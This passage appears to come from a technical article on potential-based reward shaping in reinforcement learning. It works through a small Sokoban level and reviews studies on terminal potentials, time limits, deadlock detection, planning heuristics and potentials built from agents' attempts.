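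For shaping to keep the best policy, the potential of an episode's last state must be zero. Two earlier conditions did not guarantee this. The 1999 paper required the shaping reward to be zero for moves out of a goal, which does not restrict the potential that the agent gains on the way in. In his doctoral thesis, Grześ suggested setting the shaping reward to zero for the last move into the goal, but as he explained in his 2017 paper, the agent then keeps the potential of the state just before the goal.

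Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. In the Sokoban level, the distance potential is already zero when the puzzle is solved. Setting it to zero at move 120 as well gives the deadlocked agent an extra reward of 1 on that move. This raises its discounted total from 2.70 to 3, the same total as for solving the puzzle.

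DeepMind's 2017 Sokoban reward breaks two of these rules. It rewards changes in Φ, the number of boxes on targets, but it leaves out γ and doesn't set Φ to zero when the episode ends. At γ = 0.8, this made the deadlock the best policy. A correct version would keep the 10 for solving and the penalty of 0.1 per step as the task reward, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ set to zero at every ending. Solving would then return −0.27, while the deadlock would return −0.50, no more than never pushing a box.

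## What the guarantee leaves out: learning, endings and time limits

With potential-based shaping, solving the Sokoban level remains the best policy, but the agent still gets its first large reward for the push that makes the level unsolvable. The theorem concerns complete discounted returns, but a learning algorithm works from single rewards and short sums of them, so it can settle on the wrong behaviour before it has seen the returns that would correct it. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model's progress scores as a potential in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*. They prove that the best policy stays the same, but leave open whether the agent learns faster.

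### What the algorithm sees

Even a perfect potential can fail to help an agent learn. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave a Q-learning agent the true optimal values as its potential in a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned quickly when its estimates all started at 0, but when they started at 1 or −1, it had still not converged after 100,000 steps.

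The first update explains the difference. If every estimate starts at Q₀, trying an action raises its estimate only if

task reward + shaping reward > (1 − γ)Q₀.

Under this potential, the optimal moves earn exactly 0. With Q₀ = 1, even these moves fall below the threshold, so the agent has to try every move repeatedly. With Q₀ = −1, many wrong moves exceed it, and the agent may keep repeating whichever one it tried first.

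PPO, the algorithm in several of the earlier experiments, uses a different calculation with a similar weakness. It keeps an estimate V of each state's value, and at each step it computes the error

δ = reward + γV(next) − V(current).

It then evaluates an action by the errors that follow it, with less weight on later errors. With common settings the weight falls by about 6% per step, so an error 11 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one, and an error 50 steps away counts about 5% as much. If V were correct for the shaped task, the potentials inside V would cancel the shaping reward and δ would be the same as without shaping. But early in training V is close to zero, so δ is roughly the raw reward. In the Sokoban level, this is 1.02 for the fatal push and 0.03 for a step towards the solution.

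Many programs also divide rewards by a running measure of their spread, so a shaping reward that makes the totals larger shrinks the task reward that reaches the learner.

### Pay for standing still

A potential-based reward can be split into two parts:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′).

The bracketed term measures progress. The agent receives the other term at every step, whether or not it has moved, and this term is positive when Φ is negative. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, the agent therefore receives more shaping reward for waiting the farther it is from the goal.

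In the grid worlds that Khabibullaev and Dandekar used, Φ is −1 at the start and γ is 0.99, so an agent that stands at the start earns 0.01 per step. The time limit is 324 steps. Compare that agent with one that reaches the goal in 20 steps and collects a task reward of 0.94:

| Behaviour | Discounted return | Plain sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in 20 steps | 1.78 | about 2.04 |
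| Stand at the start for 324 steps | 0.96 | 3.24 |

The discounted return ranks them correctly, as the theorem requires, but the undiscounted sum reverses the order. A designer who plots total shaped reward per episode could therefore see the curve rise as the agent gets worse.

Adding a constant c to the potential changes the pay for waiting. On an ordinary step the shaping reward becomes

γ[Φ(s′) + c] − [Φ(s) + c] = F − (1 − γ)c.

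If c is large enough to make the potential positive, waiting costs a little instead of earning a little. But a terminal state must still have a potential of zero, so on the step that ends the episode the agent loses the whole constant:

0 − [Φ(s) + c] = F − c.

Every episode that reaches a terminal state therefore loses exactly c in discounted return, and the best policy stays the same. But the reward signal at the goal becomes weaker. The shortest route in these grids takes 12 moves. With c = 1, the potential one cell from the goal is 1 − 1/12 ≈ 0.92, and the agent loses that amount when it reaches the goal. The task reward is about 0.94, so the agent receives almost no net reward for the step that completes the task.

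A positive potential also penalises slow progress. The agent loses reward on any step that raises the potential by less than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ. At γ = 0.99 and Φ(s) = 0.5, this threshold is about 0.005, which could matter for a robot that moves in very small steps.

Müller and Kudenko chose the constant to align the rewards with the starting estimates. In a grid with a reward only at the goal, they tried several constants with starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1. For each estimate, the agent reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when the constant cancelled the estimate. The same adjustment helped a neural network on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and receives a reward of −1 at every step. Only zero and the constant that offset this penalty led to reliable solutions among the constants they tried, and offsetting the penalty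 gave the best policies.

### Two grid worlds and 160 runs

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested most directly how much these effects matter. Their agent starts in one corner of a small grid and has to reach the opposite corner. A barrier with a single opening crosses the grid. The barrier is a wall in one task and lava in the other, and stepping into lava ends the episode with a task reward of 0. The map changes every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 square of cells around it.

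Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained PPO for three million steps per run, with ten runs per condition, and changed only the reward. One group received the sparse reward. Other groups also received potential-based shaping, based on either the straight-line distance or the shortest-path distance, which goes around walls and lava. A control group received the straight-line signal as a naive bonus, with no penalty for moving away from the goal. They chose the main comparisons and statistical tests before the runs.

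Their main measure is the area under the success curve, roughly the average success rate over all of training. With the sparse reward, it was 0.89 with the larger view and 0.94 with the smaller view on the wall task, and 0.56 and 0.44 respectively on the lava task. The table shows differences in this measure, with p-values corrected for the number of comparisons.

| Comparison | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view |
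|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest-path minus sparse | +0.27 (p = 0.0499) | +0.35 (p = 0.007) | −0.01 (p = 1.0) | −0.29 (p = 0.22) |
| Shortest-path minus straight-line | +0.39 (p = 0.014) | +0.34 (p = 0.010) | −0.02 (p = 1.0) | −0.17 (p = 0.42) |
| Straight-line minus sparse | −0.12 (p = 1.0) | +0.02 (p = 0.91) | +0.02 (p = 1.0) | −0.12 (p = 0.002) |
| Naive bonus minus straight-line | −0.45 (p = 0.019) | not run | −0.90 (p < 0.001) | not run |

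The shortest-path potential helped on the lava task, where the agent with the sparse reward had trouble finding the opening. Of that agent's episodes that ran out of time, 88% ended on the near side of the lava. On the wall task with the larger view, the sparse reward already worked, so there was little for shaping to improve. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential made learning clearly slower, although it has the correct form and cannot change which policy is best.

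None of the 20 runs with the naive bonus learned either task. When these agents always took the action they rated highest, they looped in almost every episode. An episode that ran out of time earned 11.0 to 11.5 in naive bonuses, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 in potential-based shaping reward. Both rewards used the same information about distance, so the difference came from their form.

The shortest-path potential also failed in three of its ten runs on the wall task with the smaller view. The agents in those runs never learned the task and circled until the time limit in almost every training episode. The other seven runs finished with success rates of at least 94%. In the failed runs, the total undiscounted reward was 2.51 to 2.77 for an episode that timed out, but only 2.11 to 2.14 for one that reached the goal, so the reward for standing still was the obvious suspected cause.

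Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested that suspicion by adding 1 to the potential, so that the agent lost reward by waiting. In the runs that learned, timing out now earned less shaping reward than reaching the goal. But two of the ten new runs also never learned, the looping rate did not fall, and success over training was 0.32 lower than with the sparse reward. The reward for standing still therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The shifted potential also nearly cancels the reward at the goal, so the test may have replaced one obstacle with another.

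The cause is still unknown. The agent may be unable to learn the right value estimates from a small view, because the potential depends on the agent's position in the whole map, so V has to reflect something the agent often can't see. The rescaling of rewards could also be the cause. Neither explanation has been ruled out. All ten runs with the sparse reward learned this task.

The experiment covers two small tasks and one set of PPO settings, which Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not tune for each reward. The shortest-path potential also comes from a complete map, so some of its benefit may come from that extra information rather than from shaping. They chose the shifted potential after seeing the loops, so that result is exploratory. The advantage of shortest-path over straight-line distance on the lava task is better supported, because it appeared with both views in planned comparisons.

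### Any ending pays out a negative potential

Setting the potential to zero where an episode ends protects the best policy, but it has an awkward side effect. The last step earns

γ × 0 − Φ(s) = −Φ(s)

which is positive whenever Φ is negative. The agent gets this payment for reaching the goal and also for stepping into lava.

Suppose the agent in the lava grid stands next to the lava, at half its starting straight-line distance from the goal. Stepping into the lava earns 0.5 immediately, while the best possible step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Dying gains nothing in the long run, because an agent that goes on to the goal also collects 0.5 in discounted shaping reward, though more slowly, plus the task reward.

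Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that this would increase deaths early in training, and it seems to have done so. These are the shares of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps:

| View | Sparse | Shortest-path | Straight-line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 0.225 | 0.289 | 0.533 |
| 5×5 | 0.187 | 0.430 | 0.582 |

The payout is probably not the only reason for the high death rates with straight-line distance. When lava lies between the agent and the goal, straight-line distance also draws the agent up to the lava, while shortest-path distance draws it to the opening. A low death rate does not mean that an agent is learning well. The naive bonus had the lowest rate, 0.077, because its agents spent their time circling.

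Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried to keep the agent out of the lava by subtracting 0.118 from the potential of the cells beside it, using the straight-line potential and the larger view. The agent then loses about 0.118 on entering such a cell and gets it back on leaving, even if it leaves by stepping into the lava, so the change increases the reward for dying. The early death rate was 0.563, slightly higher than before, and success over training hardly changed.

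The potential of a terminal state is easy to get wrong, even in a check of the theorem. Hounwanou and colleagues tested their method on a three-state task where the best policy finishes in two steps with a return of 0.9. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report a shaped return of 0.71. The final state must have kept its potential, because setting it to zero would give −0.1. The best policy stayed the same under all four potentials they tested, including one 10 to 20 times as large as the task reward. But if the final state keeps its potential, a potential of −3 everywhere would make never finishing better, with a shaped return of at least 2.0 compared with 1.47 for finishing. Their method wouldn't cause this because it uses only positive potentials, but a distance potential could.

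Müller and Kudenko give a condition for sending the right signal at every ending. If the agent's estimates start at 0 and only the goal has a reward, the potential just before an ending should lie between 0 and the goal reward. Reaching the goal then earns a positive amount, and any other ending a negative one. In the Sokoban level, with a task reward of 1 and d as the total distance from boxes to targets, a suitable choice is

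Φ = (3 − d)/4.

This is 0 at the start and 0.5 before the final push. Solving the level earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on the last move. If the agent places the lower box and then makes a fatal push that ends the episode, it loses 0.25.

### Ending a Sokoban level at deadlock

Ending an episode at deadlock leaves more time for useful practice, but it can also remove most of the punishment for getting stuck. In the Sokoban level, the 118 moves left after the two greedy pushes cannot change the outcome, but under DeepMind's 2017 reward the agent loses 0.1 on each of them. If the episode ends after the two pushes, the agent earns 1 for the box and loses only 0.2, for a total of 0.8 instead of −11.0.

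A solver that checks after every push would end the episode one move sooner, because the first push already makes the level unsolvable. A simpler program might wait until no push is possible. Without discounting, the returns are:

| Policy | No early ending | Ends when no push is possible | Ends at the first unsolvable position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve in 18 moves | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Two greedy pushes | −11.0 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
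| Place the lower box, then wait | −11.0 | −11.0 | −11.0 |
| Never push | −12.0 | −12.0 | −12.0 |

Solving the level is still the best policy here. On other levels too, solving scores higher than a quick deadlock unless it takes at least 110 moves longer. But the order of the failures changes. An agent that places the lower box correctly but can't yet finish now scores almost 12 points less than one that makes the level unsolvable in two moves.

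A half-trained agent would have good reason to give up. Suppose it solves the level in 18 moves with probability p and otherwise runs out of time with one box placed. Its expected return exceeds 0.8 only if

10.2p − 11(1 − p) > 0.8, or p > 0.56.

Until the agent solves more than half of its attempts, it gets a higher expected return from deadlocking quickly than from trying to solve the task. Ending episodes early was supposed to help it reach that success rate.

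One fix is to apply the skipped step penalties when the episode ends. If it ends after two moves, they total 118 × 0.1 = 11.8, which lowers the greedy return to −11.0. The zero-potential rule also requires subtracting the reward for the box, which lowers the return to −12.0, the same as never pushing.

A much larger penalty for deadlock could teach the agent never to push a box. A player who moves at random solves this level only once in 174 attempts, even with unlimited time. If every deadlock scored −20, that player would average about −19.8, while never pushing a box would score −12.

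The simplest remedy is to drop the step penalty and reward only solving the level, with discounting to favour short solutions. Deadlock and idling then both have a task return of 0, and ending the episode early saves computing time without rewarding failure. Any shaping potential must still be chosen carefully. Suppose Φ = −d, where d is the total distance. If a solver ends the episode at the first greedy push, that push earns a shaping reward of 3, compared with 1.02 if play continues. The potential (3 − d)/4 avoids this because it is 0 at the start, so the fatal push earns 0.

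### Time limits

A time limit can be part of the task or just a way to restart training from varied positions, and the learner should treat the two cases differently. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the first case with an agent that can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1. After jumping, it loses 1 at every further step. The best policy is to jump on the last step, but an agent that can't tell how much time is left cannot learn this, and its best option is never to jump. If the limit is part of the task, the agent therefore needs the remaining time as an input.

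If the time limit only interrupts training, the agent should add its estimate of the reward that would have followed, as it does after any other step. Programs often treat the cutoff as an ending, which teaches the agent to expect no reward after it. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of 200 time steps. With the estimate added at the cutoff, it learned to hop for at least a million time steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements from this change, especially for simulated robots that often reached the time limit, and noted that researchers often don't document which method they use.

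Potential-based shaping adds a second choice, because the designer also has to decide what potential the last state has. Take the Sokoban agent after both greedy pushes, with Φ = −1, γ = 0.99 and a task reward only for solving. Nothing it does can earn any more task reward, so the correct shaped value of its position is 0 − (−1) = 1. If the time limit interrupts it there, the learner calculates one of four values:

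| Potential at the cut | Adds an estimate of later value | Treats the cut as the end |
|---|---|---|
| Usual potential | 0.01 + 0.99 = 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Zero | 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 | 1.00 |

When a time limit interrupts an episode, the potential of the last state should keep its usual value if the learner adds an estimate of later value, and should be zero if the learner treats that state as the end. Setting the potential to zero while also adding the estimate counts the same shaping reward twice, which makes an interruption far from the goal look attractive.

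This helps explain why recent papers appear to disagree. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the usual potential at the time limit, while Müller and Kudenko set it to zero, as Grześ does. Either can be correct, depending on whether the learner's value estimates include rewards after the limit.

Müller and Kudenko's results show how a large extra reward at the end of an episode can mislead an agent. In a grid where every step gave a reward of −1, offsetting this penalty at γ = 0.95 required adding about −20 to the potential. Any ending, including a time-limit cutoff, then gave about 20 extra reward. Some of their agents got stuck moving back and forth into a square where an earlier episode had been cut off. Because the agents had no clock, they could not tell that the extra reward had come from the time limit and not from the square. In each run, the agent learned either very quickly or not at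 all.

In DeepMind's Sokoban experiments, Weber and colleagues treated the 120-step limit as an interruption by letting the learner use its value estimate for the last frame before a new level began. The learner therefore values a deadlock as if the penalty of 0.1 per step continued forever, which at γ = 0.99 adds up to 0.1/(1 − γ) = 10. A designer who wanted to end levels at deadlock would have to replace the skipped penalties with a single penalty of about 10, no matter when the deadlock occurred.

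### How much shaping helps elsewhere

On standard planning problems, shaping has made little difference. *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning* (Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) compared nine training signals on nine kinds of problem from a 2023 planning competition, keeping PPO and the network fixed. Agents trained with a terminal reward, given once at the end according to how many of the problem's goals then held, solved 40.4% of problems on average. Adding a potential based on an estimate of the remaining cost raised this to 41.6%, and a reward for every change in the number of goals met gave 39.5%.

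Some differences were larger than the averages suggest. The potential raised the share of block-stacking problems solved from 62.9% to 70.2%, but in the only domain for which Shuhailo and colleagues plot solution length, it often led to longer solutions. When the agent was rewarded only for beating its previous best number of goals, it solved 32.6% of all problems. Rewarding each milestone once stops an agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly, but evidently doesn't teach it well.

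Sokoban was one of the nine domains, and training with each reward signal led to solutions for between 4.4% and 5.1% of its levels. Because nearly all attempts failed, these results provide little evidence about which reward is better. The program stopped an attempt at a dead end only if no action was possible. A player in a deadlocked Sokoban level can usually still walk, so this rule would seldom have detected a deadlock. Shuhailo and colleagues ran each method three times and limit their conclusions to this setting.

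In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid to run. They added rewards for an upright body, a certain height and regular joint positions, either directly at every step or in potential-based form. The potential-based version learned only slightly faster, but its final results varied about half as much between runs. It was also far less sensitive to the weight of each term, which they varied from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With a target height of 0.60 metres, the robot's height while running was 0.596 metres with the direct reward and 0.639 metres with the potential-based one. The theory would suggest this difference, since a direct reward keeps encouraging the robot to stay near the target, while a potential-based one mostly cancels out.

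Jeon and colleagues left γ out of the shaping formula because including it made training unstable. That removes the pay for standing still, but it also gives up the guarantee. The shaping reward becomes

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

so with γ = 0.99 they were in effect adding a hundredth of Φ as a direct reward at every step. That is a small distortion when γ is close to 1. In the Sokoban level, leaving out γ makes the deadlock the best policy at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 solving earns 3.47 and the deadlock 1.99.

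If no good potential is available, an agent can try to make its own. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) multiply the agent's current estimate of each state's value by a constant η and use the result as the potential. On 40 Atari games, this improved a standard DQN agent's score by more than 10% in 21 games and lowered it in 6. They chose the best of six values of η for each game after seeing the scores, so these figures probably overstate the method's benefit.

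The proof that this method converges covers positive values of η only up to (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. The Atari experiments used values from 0.5 to 10, so the proof does not explain the improvements measured there. The method also helps little before the first success in a sparse-reward task. If every value estimate is still zero, the potential is zero too, and the agent has to find the goal without help.

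## Potentials that take account of walls and traps

Early in training, an agent mostly follows the first rewards it receives, so a potential is most useful if it drops on the move that makes the task unsolvable. In the Sokoban level, a potential equal to the negative distance from boxes to targets rises on that move. A potential that drops there needs more information about the task, and getting that information takes computing time, expert knowledge or many failed attempts.

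### Three kinds of distance

Straight-line distance ignores walls, so in the small maze it ranks S as closer to the goal than the first corner is, although the corner is three moves further along the route. Shortest-path distance ranks the two correctly, and in the lava grids it helped where straight-line distance did not. In a maze, shortest-path distance is also the number of moves left, because only the agent has to reach a goal.

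In Sokoban these two measures differ, because a box moves only when the player can get behind it. Here is the level again:

```
#######
#...###
#PB.T##
####.##
##TB.##
#######
```

| Measure | Start | After the correct first move, up | After the first greedy push | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes to targets, straight line | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Boxes to targets, around walls | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
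| Moves left in the full solution | 18 | 17 | infinite | infinite |

Accounting for walls doesn't change the box distances here, because each box already has a clear path to its target. Only the number of moves left shows the deadlock. That number also decreases with each of the seven walking moves before the first correct push, while the box distances stay at 3.

An infinite distance can't be used directly in a shaping reward, but discounting converts it to a finite value. If solving the level earns 1, a position n moves from the solution is worth γⁿ⁻¹ and a deadlock is worth 0. At γ = 0.99, the start is worth 0.843. Using these values as the potential gives shaping rewards of 0 for the correct first move, −0.008 for a step into a wall and −0.843 for the fatal push. When the potential was minus the box distance, the same three moves earned 0.03, 0.03 and 1.02.

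### Why the distance has to be one-way

Straight-line distance is symmetric, meaning that A is as far from B as B is from A. Shortest-path distance is symmetric too if the agent can undo every move. Pushing a box breaks this symmetry even without a deadlock. On open floor, one move pushes a box one square, but restoring the original position takes nine moves: four to walk round the box, one to push it back and four to return to the starting square.

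A symmetric distance cannot mark a deadlock at all if it also obeys the usual rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Let A be the start of the level and B the position after the fatal push. One move leads from A to B, so a symmetric distance must also put A one move from B. Then

d(B, solved) ≤ d(B, A) + d(A, solved) = 1 + 18 = 19.

The deadlock can be at most one move farther from the solution than the start is, but it should be infinitely far. The same limit applies to a neural network that maps each position to a point and measures the straight-line distance between points. A distance for irreversible tasks has to depend on direction, so that d(A, B) can be 1 while d(B, A) is infinite.

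Exact one-way distances take a lot of computation, because a program has to solve each Sokoban position it scores or prove that the position has no solution. A program that can do this for every position can already play perfectly, so exact distances are useful for training only if the agent later has to play without the solver or on levels the solver can't handle.

### Deadlock detectors

An option that takes less computation is to keep a simple potential and set it to zero wherever a quick test finds a deadlock. The potential should be positive everywhere else, so that zero is the lowest value. Take Φ = 0.9ᵈ, where d is the total box distance, and let γ be 0.99. Pushing the upper box left into the corner raises d from 3 to 4, which gives a shaping reward of −0.08. With a corner detector, the same push gives −0.73. But the greedy push to the right still gives +0.07, because the detector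 does not flag it.

A designer can catch both corners and hopeless walls with one table per level. For each target, the program starts with a single box there, pulls it backwards in every possible way and records every square it reaches. A box on any other square can never reach a target. In this level, the table marks five of the eleven floor squares as dead: the top row, the player's starting square and the bottom right corner. After the greedy pushes, neither box is on a dead square. Even combined with a test for frozen groups of boxes, such a table would have missed the quarter of deadlocks in GPT-6.1's written plans that only a full search revealed. Neither test checks whether the player can still reach the boxes that need pushing.

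A deadlock detector's mistakes do less harm in a potential than in a rule that ends the episode. If the detector wrongly flags a solvable position as deadlocked, potential-based shaping still leaves the best policy unchanged, and the agent only learns more slowly. Ending the episode at that position could cut off the only solution.

### Heuristics from classical planning

Planning programs have long estimated the distance to the goal automatically, using only a formal description of the rules. Gehring, Asai and colleagues turned two of these estimates, h^FF and h^add, into potentials in *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning*. Both are calculated on a relaxed version of the problem in which nothing the agent achieves is undone. In relaxed Sokoban, a square that was once free stays free, and a box that has moved counts as being on both its old and new squares.

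In the worked level, this relaxation detects the deadlock one move late. At the start, the shortest relaxed plan has six moves. The player pushes the upper box onto its target, walks straight through it, goes down and pushes the lower box. After the first greedy push, five moves of this plan remain. After the correct first move, up, the shortest relaxed plan has seven moves because the player has to step back down first, so the estimate favours the fatal push. The estimate becomes infinite only after the second push, because the box then starts the relaxed game in the bend and cannot move even under the relaxed rules.

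Gehring and colleagues had to deal with infinite estimates because these break the training of a neural network. They replaced the estimate h with its discounted form

h_γ = (1 − γʰ)/(1 − γ)

and used −h_γ as the potential. With γ = 0.99, an infinite estimate gives a potential of −100. Their task reward was −1 per step, so −100 is also the true value of a position from which the agent can never finish. On the worked level, the first greedy push would earn a shaping reward of 1 and the second would lose 94. The agent would quickly learn to avoid the second push, and from there it could work back to the first.

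Gehring's team tested eight kinds of problem, none of them Sokoban. With h^FF as the potential, agents reached more goals during training in all eight, rising from 4,691 to 5,089 in a block-stacking domain and from 3,475 to 5,046 in a delivery domain. With h^add, they reached fewer goals than without shaping in one domain. The h^FF gains look larger than the one or two percentage points that Shuhailo and colleagues found for a cost-based potential, but the two studies used different learning methods and counted different things. Gehring's team also let a search program use the learned values at test time, so their agents could look ahead before choosing a move.

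### Exact distances on small levels

A solver can supply exact distances if the levels are small enough. Yang, Preuss and Plaat (2021), in *Potential-based Reward Shaping in Sokoban*, did this with A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising positions first. At each step of training, A* calculated the number of moves left, d, or found that the position had no solution. The shaping reward was

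- d(s) − d(s′) if both positions were solvable
- −d(s) − 1 if the move made the level unsolvable
- 0 once the level was unsolvable.

A correct move therefore earns 1, and the first greedy push in the worked level loses 19.

This is not quite potential-based shaping, because it leaves out γ, although training used γ = 0.99, and gives deadlocks no fixed potential. In a level that takes 18 moves, an agent that causes a deadlock on the first move gets a shaping total of −19. An agent that causes one with five moves to go earns 13 and then loses 6, for a total of +7. A true potential would give both the same total before discounting. The flaw probably did little harm, because solving the level earns 18, more than any failure can.

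The experiment used 100 levels with one box, 100 with two and 60 with three, and averaged results over five training runs. On the one-box levels, agents learned to solve the set within 60,000 steps without the added reward and about four times faster with it. On the two- and three-box levels, agents with the added reward solved the set within 50,000 steps, while the others reached a success rate of only about 0.2. The agents without the added reward trained on DeepMind's 2017 reward, which is not sparse because it includes a point for each box placed. The experiment therefore compares exact distances with a count of placed boxes.

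Yang and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on. The three-box solutions averaged 11.6 moves, so a network could solve all 60 levels by memorising the right move in about 700 positions. The added reward marked each of those moves as correct, so the training was close to copying the solver's answers. DeepMind's agents, by contrast, met a new level in every episode. The 2021 results show that an exact potential speeds up learning on levels a program has already solved, but not whether the agent learns anything it could use on a new one. Yang and colleagues describe their work as a first step towards an agent that can solve new levels, and acknowledge that A* cannot solve harder levels in a reasonable time.

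### Playing backwards from the solution

In reverse Sokoban, the boxes start on the targets and the player pulls them away. Every position the player reaches this way is solvable, because the player can push the boxes back along the same route. Playing backward therefore produces examples of solvable positions without a deadlock detector.

In *Solving Sokoban with Forward-backward Reinforcement Learning*, Shoham and Elidan (2021) trained one agent to play backwards and used its games as hints for another that played forwards. The backward agent had an easier task, since it only had to pull every box off the targets, to anywhere on the board. One hint counted how many boxes stood on the same squares as in some position from the backward game. Another reversed the order in which the backward agent had removed the boxes, which gave a plan for packing them, and counted the boxes that were in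 place according to that plan.

After training on 155 beginner levels, the program solved 88 of the 90 levels in XSokoban, a standard test set that is hard for computers. Without the hints, it solved 60. It searched up to 50,000 positions per level, so these results are not comparable with those of agents that choose each move directly.

The forward agent estimated the value of a position as a weighted sum of simple features, and the learned weights are directly relevant to choosing a potential. The weight on the number of boxes on targets started out positive and then became negative, so filling a target lowered the estimate unless it followed the packing plan. The weight on the distance from boxes to targets ended up positive. Greater distance was better because the player often has to clear boxes out of the way first. Both final signs are the opposite of those in the usual Sokoban shaping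 rewards, although each weight also depends on the other features in the sum. A third feature, the number of separate regions that boxes and walls divide the floor into, had a negative weight. In the worked level, the first greedy push raises this number from two to three, so the feature correctly penalizes that push.

The hints can still mislead. If the backward player starts in the upper room of the worked level, it has to remove the upper box first, which gives the correct plan of placing the lower box first. If it starts in the lower corridor, it can pull the lower box right, step up and pull the upper box down. Both boxes are then off their targets after three moves, but the resulting plan wrongly places the upper box first. The position it reaches is solvable, but the forward player can't reach it from the start of the level. Shoham and Elidan used the hints only as inputs to the value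 estimate, so the agent could learn how far to trust them. The finished estimate could serve as a potential for another agent, but Shoham and Elidan did not test this.

### Potentials from the agent's own attempts

All these methods need either the rules of the game or a solver. Several methods for training language-model agents instead build the potential from a batch of attempts at the same task. In Feng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RewardFlow*, the steps are as follows:

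1. The agent attempts the same level eight times.
2. The program merges identical board positions from different attempts into one map, with an arrow for each move that an attempt made.
3. Starting from the solved positions, it follows the arrows backwards and finds each position's distance d to a success.
4. It sets Φ = 0.9ᵈ, or zero if no recorded path leads to a success.
5. Each move earns the change in Φ. The program compares this reward with those of other moves from the same position, then adds a signal for whether the whole attempt succeeded.

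Suppose that in the worked level five attempts begin with the greedy push and three begin by going up. One of those three solves the level in 18 moves, so the start has a potential of 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.150. The greedy push reduces the potential to zero, while going up raises it by about 0.017. The two attempts that went up and failed later also get credit for their first move. The potential drops on the fatal push even though the program has no deadlock detector.

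The method scores a position zero if no attempt went on to succeed from it, so a solvable position can get the same score as a deadlock. If all eight attempts fail, every potential is zero. A player moving at random solves this level once in 174 tries, so about 95% of batches of eight random attempts would contain no success. Feng's team also used the game's ordinary rewards in training, and these can still provide some guidance when a whole batch fails.

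A three-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 49.5% of randomly generated 6-by-6 Sokoban boards, compared with 22.9% for the best of the other training methods. A seven-billion-parameter model solved 67.4%, compared with 37.8%. Much of this advantage may come from faster learning. With larger batches and twice as many training steps, the smaller model reached 81.8%, compared with 78.4% for GiGPO, a rival method that scores each move by how the attempt containing it ended.

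Feng and colleagues also tried averaging over the positions that follow each position, instead of taking the shortest path to success. This made almost no difference on household tasks but lowered success in Sokoban from 49.5% to 33.6%, probably because many Sokoban positions have one good continuation and several fatal ones. Such a position gets full credit under the shortest-path method, while averaging lowers its score for mistakes the agent can avoid.

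RewardFlow loses the guarantee of potential-based shaping because it leaves out γ, lets solved positions keep a potential of 1 and rescales the rewards separately at each position. Feng and colleagues prove the weaker result that, before rescaling, a successful attempt has a higher total reward than a failed one from the same start, provided the map includes every move in both. In a test on household tasks, the rewards for single moves could not replace the outcome signal. The agent succeeded 7.0% of the time with the move rewards alone, 59.4% with the outcome signal alone and 75.5% with both.

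Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, build a similar map but treat a position with no recorded success as one step farther away than the farthest position with a known path, so that harsh penalties don't discourage exploration. That makes sense where most such positions are just unexplored. In Sokoban, many of them are deadlocks, and a distance of 19 instead of infinity understates how much worse they are than solvable positions.

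*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses no map and sets the potential of a position to the average return of all visits to it within the batch. In the example above, ignoring discounting and assuming one visit per attempt, the start scores 1/8, the position after going up 1/3 and the position after the greedy push 0. Going up therefore earns about 0.21, and the greedy push loses 0.125. A position from which every attempt failed scores zero here too, apart from any penalties for invalid actions. But a solvable position also scores close to zero if the agent nearly always fails from there, because the average measures how well the agent currently plays rather than how well it could.

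The program gives the potential more weight on tasks where the agent rarely succeeds, and full weight where it always fails. When the agent always fails, however, the potentials are all zero, so the extra weight has little effect. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the potentials are noisy when successes are rare, and they do not claim that their method preserves the best policy. They tested it on household tasks and online shopping, not on Sokoban. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method completed 75.0% of shopping tasks, against 71.5% for the best competing method, but it did slightly worse than that same method in unfamiliar households.

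### Potentials from a vision-language model

A vision language model can judge progress before the agent has ever succeeded. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses a small one to judge which image in each random pair from the agent's experience is closer to a written goal. A second network learns to score images in agreement with these judgments. The method maps the scores to the range from 0 to 0.9, just below the goal reward of 1, and uses them as the potential, with zero for terminal states. As new judgments arrive, it updates the scores and recalculates the stored rewards.

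This method keeps the potential-based form, so its guarantee holds even when the model is wrong, as it often was. On seven robot-arm tasks, 48% to 75% of the model's answers were correct, while always choosing the same image would score 49.5%. On a door-opening task, Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model's answers with artificial ones of known accuracy. Even when every answer was wrong, agents started slowly but eventually did better than those with only the sparse reward. By contrast, adding the model's scores directly to the reward interfered with learning in three of the five main tasks.

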